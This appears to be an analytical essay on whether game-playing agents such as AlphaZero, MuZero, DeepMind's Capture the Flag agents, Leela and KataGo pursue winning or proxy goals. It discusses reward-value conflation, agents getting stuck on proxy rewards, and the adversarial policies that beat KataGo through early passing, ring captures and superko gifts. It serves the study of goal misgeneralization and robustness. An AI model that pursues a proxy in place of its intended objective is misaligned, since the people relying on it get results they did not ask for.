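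The true result of a game affects AlphaZero both as the training target z and through finished positions inside the search. It affects MuZero only through z. Once training ends, MuZero's procedure for choosing a move contains nothing about the win condition except what the network has learned.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Someone who saw only the match results could not tell which program scores checkmates by the rules and which scores them by a forecast.

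### When a forecast becomes the goal

If MuZero chooses its moves entirely by forecasts, its goal might seem to be high forecasts, with winning as a side effect. Marklund and colleagues study what happens when an agent treats an estimate of future success as the goal to maximize. Their three-state example, which appeared earlier with an arbitrary reward of M/20 for the instrumental state, also shows what this mistake leads to.

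Suppose the terminal goal gives a reward of 20, the instrumental state gives a reward of −1, and the agent has a one in fifteen chance of leaving the common state each time it tries. A full cycle then takes 17 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 1.1 per step, which is the most any policy can achieve. A state's *value* is how much future reward an agent can expect from there. Relative to the common state, the instrumental state has a value of about 16.8 and the terminal goal about 18.9. The two values are close because the instrumental state is only one step from the terminal goal.

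Suppose an agent receives these values as rewards. If it stays in the instrumental state, it collects 16.8 per step. If it completes the 17-step cycle, it collects 16.8 and 18.9 once each, an average of about 2.1 per step. It therefore stays in the instrumental state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

A partial confusion is enough. Marklund and colleagues define a degree of conflation β, where the agent's reward function is equivalent to

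(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.13. If the terminal goal is worth 1,000 and the chance of leaving the common state is one in a thousand, the threshold drops to about 0.002. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation leads to the worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The theorem covers only this example, but they expect other environments to be vulnerable when the rewarding states are hard to revisit and some states that can lead to future reward are easy to revisit but yield poor rewards themselves.

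Montezuma's Revenge has both features. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. An agent whose reward function came from human judgements climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. People had rated that position highly because of where it led, but the learning method turned their approval into a reward for being there.

Chess has similar features, since checkmate ends the game while a winning position can last for many moves. Neither AlphaZero nor MuZero adds up its forecasts over those moves. At the end of each line it examines, the search counts one forecast in place of the rest of the game, so spending twenty moves in a position rated 0.95 leads to the same 0.95 as spending none. If the forecast were collected as a reward on every move, those twenty moves would total 19, compared with 1 for an immediate mate. The actual search neither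 rewards nor penalizes delay, since a win scores +1 however long it takes.

A milder worry is that an agent might aim for positions with high forecasts, whether or not they lead to wins. Where the forecasts are wrong, this goal can conflict with winning, but an agent that wanted to win and believed the same forecasts would make the same mistakes. The two goals lead to different choices only if the agent also has access to the true result. AlphaZero has this access in finished positions. If a line ends with AlphaZero's own king in checkmate, the search scores it −1, even if the network would have given the position 0.9. MuZero would use the 0.9. So AlphaZero's design, unlike MuZero's, gives some evidence against the goal of high forecasts.

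AlphaZero and MuZero received no reward for promising positions during self-play. But Marklund and colleagues note that designers often reward progress on purpose, because frequent rewards speed up learning, and that reward functions found by simulated evolution often include instrumental goals for the same reason. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents learned from reward functions of this kind.

### Capture the Flag: thirteen rewards, none for winning

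In training, each match has two teams of two. To score, a player takes the flag from the opposing base, carries it home and touches her own team's flag, which must be at the base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag she is carrying and returns to her base after a delay. Each player sees the game only from her own position.

An agent rewarded only with +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the match learned nothing. A five-minute match contains 4,500 steps, and it is very hard to tell from a single number at the end which of them mattered. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own *internal rewards* for thirteen events during play. The table shows whether each event starts out as a reward or a penalty, and how many points the original game, Quake III Arena, awards for it.

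| Event | Internal reward at the start | Points in the original game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent captures the flag | Positive | 6 |
| Teammate captures the flag | Positive | 5 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | Positive | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent who does not have the flag | Positive | 1 |
| Agent picks up the flag | Positive | 1 |
| Agent returns its team's flag | Positive | 1 |
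| Teammate picks up the flag | Positive | 0 |
| Teammate returns the team's flag | Positive | 0 |
| Opponents tag the agent while it has the flag | Negative | 0 |
| Opponents tag the agent while it does not have the flag | Negative | 0 |
| Opponents capture the flag | Negative | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | Negative | 0 |
| Opponents return their flag | Negative | 0 |

Training works on two levels. On the inner level, each of the thirty agents learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize its own internal rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99. At fifteen steps a second, a reward half a minute away counts for about 1% as much as an immediate one, so each agent learns mainly from what happens within a few seconds of its actions.

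The outer level, called *population-based training*, selects agents for winning. The training program regularly compares two agents by estimating, from their match results, how often a team of one would beat a team of the other. If the difference is large enough, the weaker agent copies the stronger one's network, internal rewards and training settings. Each copied reward or setting then usually has a 5% chance of changing, typically by 20% up or down. Over about 450,000 matches, the rewards that produce winning players spread through the population.

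Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opposing flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opposing team capturing a flag doubled. A player has to pick up the flag to capture it, but can pick it up repeatedly without ever scoring. Selection for winning may have reduced the pickup reward for that reason, although Jaderberg and colleagues did not test this explanation.

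The agents' internal rewards differ from the win condition however well the outer level works. Each agent looks up its reward for an event in a table with thirteen entries, so the reward depends only on the event. A capture earns the same reward at 0–0 in the first minute as at 10–0 with ten seconds left, when it can no longer affect who wins. Unlike potential-based shaping rewards, these rewards don't have to cancel out by the end of the match, so they aren't guaranteed to lead to the same play as a reward for winning.

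The Capture the Flag agents are the clearest of the three cases because their designers deliberately put a proxy into the reward, as the agents could not learn without one. In AlphaZero, training might have produced a proxy goal by accident. The finished Capture the Flag agents may not pursue their internal rewards, since an agent rewarded for winning can learn to pursue a proxy, and an agent rewarded for a proxy can learn to pursue winning. The outer level also copies whole networks and not just reward tables, so a habit that wins matches can spread even if no event rewards it. But such a habit would have to survive further training on the thirteen rewards. Anyone who claims that the agents pursue winning itself has to explain how they acquired that goal from a reward that doesn't include winning.

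### What the matches show

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agents, which they call FTW (For the Win), in tournaments with forty people with experience of similar games. On maps new to both sides, a team of two FTW agents captured an average of sixteen more flags per match than a team of two humans. In these tournaments, the only humans who beat a team of two agents had an agent as a teammate, and those mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning.

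We would expect such results from a team that tries to win, but also from one that tries to collect capture rewards and avoid capture penalties, because a team that does this well enough ends up far ahead. The two goals conflict mainly near the end of close matches, and such matches are rare for a team that wins by sixteen flags.

Part of the margin also comes from speed and accuracy. The agents typically attempted a tag 258 milliseconds after an opponent came into view, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their attempts succeeded, against 48% for humans. When the researchers discarded some of the successful tags, reducing accuracy to about 40%, the agents' win rate against scripted bots fell only from 100% to 90%, so accuracy alone doesn't explain their wins. But an agent with fast reactions can win while pursuing many different goals, so a high win rate is weaker evidence that its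 goal is to win.

Jaderberg and colleagues also compared weaker versions of the agent. One test was *fetch*, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. None of the agents in this table had trained on it.

| Version | Trained with | Reward | Flags per fetch match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play with game points | Copies of itself | Fixed points | 9 |
| Population with game points | Other agents | Fixed points | 14 |
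| FTW with a simpler network | Other agents | Evolved internal rewards | 23 |
| Full FTW | Other agents | Evolved internal rewards | 37 |

The main change from the second row to the third is the reward, and the number of flags rises by more than half. The full agent adds a network whose two parts run at different speeds, which improves its memory and coordination. Jaderberg and colleagues used the test to measure how well teammates cooperate while navigating a new map.

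In Fetch, which has no opponents, a team has won as soon as it captures one flag, yet the full FTW agents went on to capture 37. A reward for each capture would encourage this, but the extra captures are only weak evidence against the goal of winning. An agent whose goal is to win also has no reason to stop once its lead is safe, and if it has only ever played against opponents, it might act as if some could still arrive. A stronger test would make further captures risky for a team in the lead.

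### What the random maps rule out

A program generated an indoor map for each match, so most of these maps were new to the agents. The program placed rooms at random on a grid, filled the space between them with winding corridors, and put a flag in a base room at each end. It then rotated the map by a random amount so the agents could not use the sky to tell direction. The outdoor maps came from a set of 1,000 hilly landscapes, and ten in roughly the same style were held back for testing.

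This variety of maps is strong evidence that the agents did not learn goals tied to particular places. An agent that had learned to run to fixed coordinates, follow a memorized route or head in a certain compass direction would have failed on most indoor maps. If every match had taken place on one map, any of those habits could have looked like a goal of capturing flags.

The indoor maps do not rule out other location-based goals, because some features were the same on every map. The red team's base was always red, the blue team's was always blue, and each flag's home was in its team's base. An agent could therefore be aiming for the room in the opponents' colour, not for the flag. The maps were also symmetrical about their centre, so the opposing base was always diagonally opposite an agent's own. New maps from the same generator cannot separate these goals from the goal of reaching the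 flag's home. Ordinary play can to some extent, because flags move. If a carrier drops the flag in a corridor, an agent should go there if it wants the flag but not if it wants the red room.

The random maps have no bearing on goals defined by events. Capturing as many flags as possible, tagging as many opponents as possible and winning the match make equal sense on every map.

In a separate study, the FTW agents depended on location in a different way, by keeping to the same routes. Two professional game testers played repeatedly against a pair of the agents on one complex map, which the agents had never seen in training. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently. They had drawn maps of the agents' favourite routes and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. When the map changed every match, the testers found no such strategy and won only 25% of games. The agents'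 failure to change their routes shows that their ability to adapt was limited, but it is not evidence for one goal over another, because an agent that valued only its internal rewards would have been losing those too.

### Does the designers' code settle the matter?

A sceptic could reply that there is no need to infer AlphaZero's goal from its games, since its designers wrote down what the program optimizes. The search picks the moves with the best prospects, the rules define a win, and the training target is the game's result. Material appears nowhere in the code. On this view, there is no point in asking whether AlphaZero has some other goal.

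The sceptic's claim is more accurate for some parts of the program than for others. The table shows what each agent's published design specifies.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero | Capture the Flag agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What scores finished games during look-ahead | The rules | The network's forecast | Nothing, as there is no tree search |
| What the value forecast predicts | Final result | Final result | Future internal rewards |
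| What the policy learns from | The search's choices | The search's choices | Internal rewards |
| Where the match result enters training | As the target for every forecast | As the target for every forecast | In deciding which agents to copy |

The reply is largely correct for AlphaZero's search. The code counts a checkmate found by the search as +1, whatever the network has learned, so a hidden preference for material could not change that score. This evidence from the code raises the prior odds that AlphaZero's goal is winning, and it is better evidence than any number of won games.

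Reading the code is less decisive about rule-bound proxies. If someone edited AlphaZero's copy of the rules so that giving checkmate loses, but left the network unchanged, the search would score each checkmate it found as −1 for the side that gave it, and would avoid the mating move. This would suggest that the search pursues winning rather than checkmate only if the rules are information that the agent has about its game. If the rules are part of the agent, the edit gave it a new goal instead of revealing the old one. The code is the same under both descriptions, so reading it cannot settle which is right.

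The designers' code specifies how AlphaZero's search behaves, but not how its network makes forecasts. The code specifies what the forecasts should match in training, and training sets the millions of numbers that produce them. A network could forecast results well by responding to material, king safety or features that have no name, and the code would be the same in every case. Under the edited rules, the network's forecasts would still favour positions where its side was about to give checkmate, while the search would reject any checkmate it found. AlphaZero would probably play for checkmate until its search found one coming, and only then avoid it.

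The stronger half of the sceptic's argument fails for MuZero, because its search contains no rule for winning that anyone could read or edit. Any goal it has beyond "choose moves with good forecasts" is therefore in the network. For the Capture the Flag agents, the designers' equations include two objectives. The inner level maximizes internal rewards, and the outer level selects for wins. If the sceptic treats the inner objective as the agents' goal, it follows that the agents do not pursue winning for its own sake. A sceptic who chooses the outer objective instead has to explain why a rule for copying agents should count as a goal of the agents it copies.

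## Proxies that ordinary match play can rule out

Step 2 of the argument needs a goal that leads to the same moves as winning, and most goals that people might suggest for a game program do not. Chess and Go have an enormous number of positions even under one win condition, so a proxy that conflicts with winning in a small share of them will become apparent if the agent plays enough games. A critic can therefore accept the argument's logic and still reply that it matters little in practice, because the play of strong programs already rules out the obvious proxies. The critic is largely right about material, margin of victory and speed of victory.

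### Material in chess

Chess players know AlphaZero for giving up pawns and pieces in return for a lasting advantage. But a sacrifice is evidence against a goal of holding material only if the agent never wins the material back. An agent with that goal that looked far enough ahead would give up a rook to win a queen six moves later. It might even play a slow sacrifice, if the attack eventually won more material than the agent gave up.

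Giving a piece away for nothing is clearer evidence, and Leela Chess Zero has a reputation for doing so. Volunteers built this open-source program to reproduce AlphaZero's method. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) reports that by 2020 it had surpassed AlphaZero's published strength. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, a 2020 thread on the program's forum, one poster complained that Leela gives pieces away. Another, glbchess64, answered that it does this when it predicts the result will be no worse, and that this does not lower its rating, which depends on results.

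When an agent can lose a piece without changing the result, an agent pursuing winning has no reason to prefer either keeping or losing it, while an agent pursuing material must keep it. Suppose the first gives the piece away one time in twenty, and the second does so by mistake one time in a thousand. Each time an agent gives a piece away in such a position, the odds that it is pursuing winning rather than material are multiplied by fifty. The forum posts contain impressions rather than counts, but at that ratio a few genuine cases are enough to rule out every preference for material except the kind that cancels out by the end of the game, as in potential-based shaping. No behaviour could reveal a preference of that kind.

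### The margin of victory in Go

In Go, the player with more points wins, after the second player receives a bonus called *komi*, typically 7.5 points. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) explains that a position with a positive average margin can still offer less than a 50% chance of winning. Suppose one move leads to a win by 20.5 points 40% of the time and a loss by half a point 60% of the time. Its average margin is 0.4 × 20.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 7.9 points. Another move always wins by half a point. An agent that maximizes its average margin plays the first move, unlike one that maximizes its chance of winning.

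AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, gave up points in a way that fits winning better. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, cite moves 210 and 214 of one AlphaGo game as examples of its wasteful endgame play, and trace them to a reward that counts only wins and losses. Their own Go program, SAI, uses a formula that shows why. If a player expects to finish d points ahead, komi included, her chance of winning is roughly

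P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where β is larger when the estimate of d is more reliable. Take β = 1. A player who is ten points ahead and wastes one of them lowers her chance of winning from 99.995% to 99.988%. A player who drops from half a point ahead to half a point behind goes from 62% to 38%. To an agent pursuing winning, the second point is worth about three thousand times as much as the first. To an agent pursuing the margin, they are worth the same. Wasted points in a decided game are therefore good evidence against the margin as a goal.

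The same flatness appears when a program is far behind. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* discusses the fourth game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, in which AlphaGo's play collapsed once its chance of winning dropped. Moves 87 and 161 were threats that Lee could easily refute, and they either lost points or reduced AlphaGo's later opportunities. An agent pursuing the margin would have tried to keep the loss small, so these moves rule out that goal. They give little support to winning as the goal, since an agent trying to win should have kept its opportunities, and they may simply be errors.

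To reward the margin of victory, Pasqualini and colleagues changed an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero so that its network predicted the final score difference and its search maximized it. They trained this program, Leela Zero Score, on a 9 × 9 board for 1.4 million games of self-play. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, then played it fifteen times and won fourteen, though the program had often held a clear advantage. Several times, in a balanced position, it played for a larger score instead of a narrow win and lost as a result.

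A margin goal would produce this pattern, and a human opponent noticed it within fifteen ordinary games. Selection for winning did not remove it, even though a new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them. Some of the program's other faults look more like a lack of skill. A good score-maximizer would sacrifice a few stones for a better final result, but the program would not, and it failed to foresee its opponent's sacrifices. Against ordinary SAI networks, it won 48% of games against one rated about 3000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3500. The overreaching could therefore be partly misjudgement, since a player who loses by overreaching also ends up with a worse margin.

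### Adding the score to the objective

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which learns by AlphaZero's method but also uses the score in two ways. One is to have its network predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. These predictions help it learn because they give more specific feedback than the result alone. If a game is lost because the network misjudged a corner, for example, the ownership prediction will have a large error in that corner. However, a program could predict the score without preferring a larger margin.

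The other use does change the objective. KataGo's search maximizes a combination of the chance of winning and a term that rises nonlinearly with the score. Suppose a win counts as +1, a loss as −1, and each point of margin adds or subtracts 0.01, up to a limit of 0.2. A safe move that wins by 2.5 points is then worth 1.025, and one that wins by 8.5 points is worth 1.085. The program would choose the larger win, whereas a program rewarded only for winning would be indifferent. If the 8.5-point move carried a 5% risk of losing by half a point, its value would fall to about 0.98 and the program would choose the safer move.

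SAI shows how such a change affects play. In its score-seeking mode, the search evaluates positions as if the leading player had to give up some bonus points, which makes the game look closer than it is. At the extreme setting, every position looks balanced and the program tries to win every point. The mode changes the quantity that the search maximizes but not the network. Morandin and colleagues report that it pushes the program towards higher scores. They also report that SAI makes fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero, the open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero on which SAI and Leela Zero Score are based. SAI's network also differs from Leela Zero's, so score-seeking may not be the only reason.

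The goals "win" and "win, and by more if possible" can favor different moves when a player has a safe lead and there are still points to take, which happens often in ordinary games. This is why changing SAI's objective changed its moves. Replacing its reward for winning with a reward for finishing with more points than the opponent, komi included, would have changed no moves, because those two goals are equivalent, like "win" and "take the last stone" in the stone game.

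### Leela's slow wins

AlphaZero's reward treats all wins alike, so it gives a program no incentive to finish a chess game quickly. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) connects this to moves that look clearly suboptimal to people once victory is certain. Any won position with both a short and a long route to checkmate can distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of winning as fast as possible, because only the second goal requires the short route.

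Leela often took longer than necessary to win. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a discussion on the chess programming forum TalkChess, a user describes how it sacrificed pieces for nothing in won endgames and played properly only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A program that did not know how to win would not play better as the deadline approached, so Leela's delay looks like indifference to speed and rules out a fast win as its terminal goal.

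Other tests confirm that Leela rarely throws away a win or a draw in a simple endgame. Haque and colleagues checked its moves in every nontrivial position with three or four pieces against *tablebases*, which list the result of perfect play from each position. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed that result. With 400 simulations per move, a strong Leela network made no mistakes with three pieces. It made 36 in about 2.1 million positions with a queen on each side, and 423 in about 4.7 million with a pawn on each side. Because a slow win counted as correct, these figures measure how well Leela keeps a result, not how directly it wins. Haque and colleagues left that for later work, including how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule.

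Leela's developers changed the program instead of its reward for winning. In May 2020 they added a *moves left head*, an extra output that predicts how many moves remain in the game (Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*). They planned to have the search use it to prefer shorter wins, including in training games, so that the network would learn to stop "shuffling". A user in *Lc0 Game Length*, another TalkChess discussion, later judged that the new output made Leela drag out won games less but did not seem to make it stronger. This is what one would expect if slow wins had not been hurting its results, though the user's report is informal and not based on a controlled comparison.

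Match play can also provide evidence that an agent's goal is something other than winning. Warren D. Smith, a poster in 123's thread, described a tournament game in which Leela gave up its queen. He assumed that the position was a draw before and after the sacrifice, but thought that keeping the queen would have left reasonable chances of a win against an opponent who makes mistakes. Leela may therefore have been playing for the best result against a perfect opponent, or a copy of itself, rather than for a win against its actual opponent. In self-play the opponent is always about as strong as the agent, so the agent has little reason to learn to set problems for weaker players. Smith suggested training Leela with unequal amounts of thinking time, so that it would meet both weaker and stronger opponents. One game and one reader's judgement are thin evidence, but the proxy is plausible, and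 ordinary matches against weaker players could test it.

### Connect Four and Chomp

In chess and Go, an observer usually has to guess whether a strange move was a mistake. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) avoided this problem in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* by training AlphaZero-style programs on two games for which a computer can calculate perfect play.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of six rows and seven columns, and the first to line up four wins. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. Every Chomp position has a *Grundy number*, which is zero exactly when the player to move will lose against perfect play. The right strategy is always to leave the opponent a position whose Grundy number is zero, just as a good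 player in the stone game leaves a multiple of three.

Kong and colleagues trained one version by the ordinary method and a second with the same self-play, search and reward for results, plus a training signal that favoured the solver's moves. They trained each version three times, recorded 60 games of it playing itself, and tested it in positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Moves matching the solver | Matches in random positions |
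| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connect Four | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

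On both rectangular Chomp boards, the ordinary version made a mistake on the first move of every game. It played perfectly in the sample games that Kong and colleagues print for square boards, where the winning strategy is much simpler. Showing the network the last three positions instead of one lowered the match rate to 48.3% on the smaller rectangular board and left it about the same on the larger one.

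Some of the Connect Four mistakes may only reflect indifference to how quickly a game ends. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, but the program's reward does not depend on speed. In the sample game for the ordinary version, eight moves differ from the solver's choice. Three only make a win slower or a loss faster. The other five change the result, beginning with the first move, which turns a won game into a lost one.

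Indifference cannot explain the mistakes in Chomp. The solver identifies a best move only when the player to move can force a win, and every other move gives that win away. On the 9 × 10 board, the ordinary version gave away the win in 313 of 800 such positions.

The remaining explanations are a lack of skill and a proxy. Each Chomp program trained on only 7,000 games of self-play, and the mistakes become rarer late in the game, when few squares remain. Both facts suggest a lack of skill. But a proxy in the network could produce the same pattern, because an AlphaZero-style search scores finished games by the rules, and near the end it can reach enough of them to override the network's evaluations. The second version's success is also consistent with both explanations, because training on the solver's moves would correct a network that valued the wrong thing as well as one that judged positions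 badly.

A better test would be to name a proxy and check whether it predicts the agent's particular mistakes. For example, an agent that wanted to remove as many squares as possible would err by taking too many, while an agent that was merely inaccurate would err in both directions. Leela Zero Score also errs in a consistent direction, by overreaching. Kong and colleagues do not test any specific proxy on their programs, and they cautiously attribute the mistakes to a weak learning signal.

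Their data also give a reason to expect some departures from perfect play even from an agent that pursues winning. In Connect Four, the ordinary version faced 814 positions that it would have lost against a perfect opponent, but it won from 117 of them because its copy made mistakes. A network trained on those results learns which positions win against a fallible copy. A move that the solver rejects might give the best chance of winning against that opponent, so a low match rate does not by itself show that the agent pursues something other than winning.

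### The goals that survive

Connect Four and Chomp also show what this kind of evidence can and cannot rule out. On the 10 × 11 board, the second version played all 793 of its scored moves correctly. Those moves rule out any proxy that would have required a different move in the same positions. They do not rule out proxies that conflict with winning in other positions, and the same version made mistakes in 6 of 35 random positions. Even perfect play in every legal position would not rule out the goal of making the opponent take the poisoned square, because that goal is the same as winning until someone changes the rule.

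In chess, Leela's habit of giving away material and winning slowly is equally consistent with a goal of winning and a goal of reaching checkmate for its own sake. In Go, AlphaGo's wasted points are equally consistent with a goal of winning and a goal of having more points than the opponent. Playing more games, or playing against opponents trained specifically to defeat the program, can rule out further statistical proxies, but neither can distinguish these two goals from the goal of winning.

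## Whether forced losses in Go reveal a goal or a gap in skill

A program's usual opponents may never reach the positions where its goal or its judgement goes wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries to find such positions against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversaries could only place stones or pass, and they beat KataGo under its normal win condition. Such a loss might reveal a proxy goal or a capability failure.

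### Training an opponent against one program

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and let only the adversary learn. They used AlphaZero's method, except that whenever the adversary's search reached KataGo's turn, it took a move from KataGo's own network instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. The adversary began with a random network and first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a harder version.

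The trained adversaries beat KataGo, which is stronger than any professional, but they lose to amateurs. Their wins must therefore come from specific weaknesses in KataGo, not from better play in general.

KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches. Wang and colleagues measure this in *visits* per move, which are much like the simulations in AlphaZero's search. They estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 visits.

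### Passing too early

A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The first adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the computer counted the points. Under the scoring rules it used, the scattered stones stopped much of KataGo's area from counting as territory. The adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, although its training took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

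Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them before counting. According to the forum post *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), some Go players dismissed the first draft of the study because it seemed to rely on quirks of one set of rules. If KataGo was playing by the human convention, it made no mistake under that convention. Its goal would have been to lead by human counting, which is the same as winning under some scoring rules but not others.

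Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules they had configured it to use, and that it had trained on variants of these rules. The rules varied from game to game during training, no other set was more common than the one they used, and the network receives the current rules as input. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass more like a human.

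This reply shows that the test was fair, but a network can receive the rules and still not use them. The network's forecasts are better evidence of what went wrong. In a sample of 250 games, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, yet it lost 247 of them. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

With a search of only 32 visits per move, KataGo no longer lost to this adversary. This is probably because the losing line is very short, just a pass by each side, and KataGo's search, like AlphaZero's, scores finished games by the rules. A search that scored them by human counting would have kept passing. This is good evidence that the program as a whole was not playing to win by human counting, but the network on its own might still be estimating something closer to a human count.

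### Groups that form a ring

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The passing adversary lost all 1,600 games against this version, so they trained a second adversary to beat it.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. The second adversary first builds a small group that KataGo can easily surround. KataGo's stones form a ring around that group, and the adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with moves that even a beginner might find, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary then captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

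| KataGo's visits per move | Restriction on passing | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are less certain because each comes from only fifty games. But a search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical fix.

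People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

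### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from ring positions. The original adversary gradually lost its advantage. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had by then run for longer. For the second, they alternately trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built with a *transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant points directly, whereas KataGo's convolutional network builds up its evaluation from neighbouring points.

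| Program | Attack | Program's visits | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

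In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no benefit. It then needs to capture one back, but the *superko* rule forbids that move because it would repeat an earlier board position.

The defences increased the compute needed for attacks but did not prevent them. Since the transformer program had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause. They suspect self-play, because a program may explore little when its opponent has the same strength and reasoning.

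Rings may also be too rare for ordinary training to correct the error. A contributor to the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Judging them correctly would probably take a more complex method that is harder to learn, and so few games would do little to reinforce it. A proxy goal that conflicted with winning only in positions this rare could survive self-play for the same reason.

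No one appears to have published a similar test of KataGo's networks from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether a new ring adversary would still beat them. KataGo has since added support for transformers. In 2026 the professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, apparently without this kind of attack.

### Two readings of the same loss

KataGo may be trying to win but wrongly predicting that the ring is safe. Alternatively, it may be pursuing a proxy, such as having groups that look safe, which usually helps it win but does not in ring positions.

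Suppose KataGo can either rescue a ring of stones and win, or take ten points elsewhere and lose. If its goal is to win and it estimates a 99% chance of winning after either move, it may take the points. If its goal is to have groups that look safe, and the ring already looks safe, it may also take the points. The adversary wins in both cases, so its win rate measures how often the attack works but does not show which goal KataGo has.

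The proxy-goal explanation also requires KataGo to misjudge a doomed ring of stones as safe. But that mistake can make KataGo lose even if its goal is to win, so the losses give no reason to add a proxy goal. KataGo also gives some weight to its score, but that does not explain the losses either, because losing a large ring ruins its score too.

A proxy goal could explain the losses without a misjudgement if KataGo predicted the capture but its play favoured another goal over winning. Its forecasts are strong evidence against this. In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before the capture. If it had been giving up the game for another goal, it should have forecast a loss much earlier.

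High win forecasts do not rule out every proxy, because the network may base its forecasts partly on how safe its groups look. It would then forecast a win whenever they looked safe, even when it was about to lose. A tester has to look at other positions to find out whether the network has a general preference for safe-looking groups or makes a specific error about rings.

Wang and colleagues did this by changing one or two stones to break a ring. In their examples, the change did not affect the safety of any group, the number of liberties or the best next moves, but it dramatically changed many KataGo networks' evaluations. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly as information travels around the ring, which makes the group seem much safer than it is. This would be an error about the position, which could mislead a program with either goal.

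A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an online article about the attacks, suggests instead that the adversary keeps the disaster too many moves away for KataGo to notice. Delay probably affects the search, but it cannot explain why breaking a ring changes the evaluation so much when the best next moves stay the same.

KataGo's reputation comes from ordinary games, where large rings are rare, so it can be superhuman and still lack a skill that beginners have. Wu, quoted by Scientific American, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

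### Does deeper search repair the play?

If KataGo loses because it misjudges the ring, a search that reaches the capture should correct its play. Wang and colleagues took ten lost games and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. In all ten positions, it had searched 1,600 visits and chosen a losing move.

| Visits | Winning move ranked first |
| --- | --- |
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
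| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

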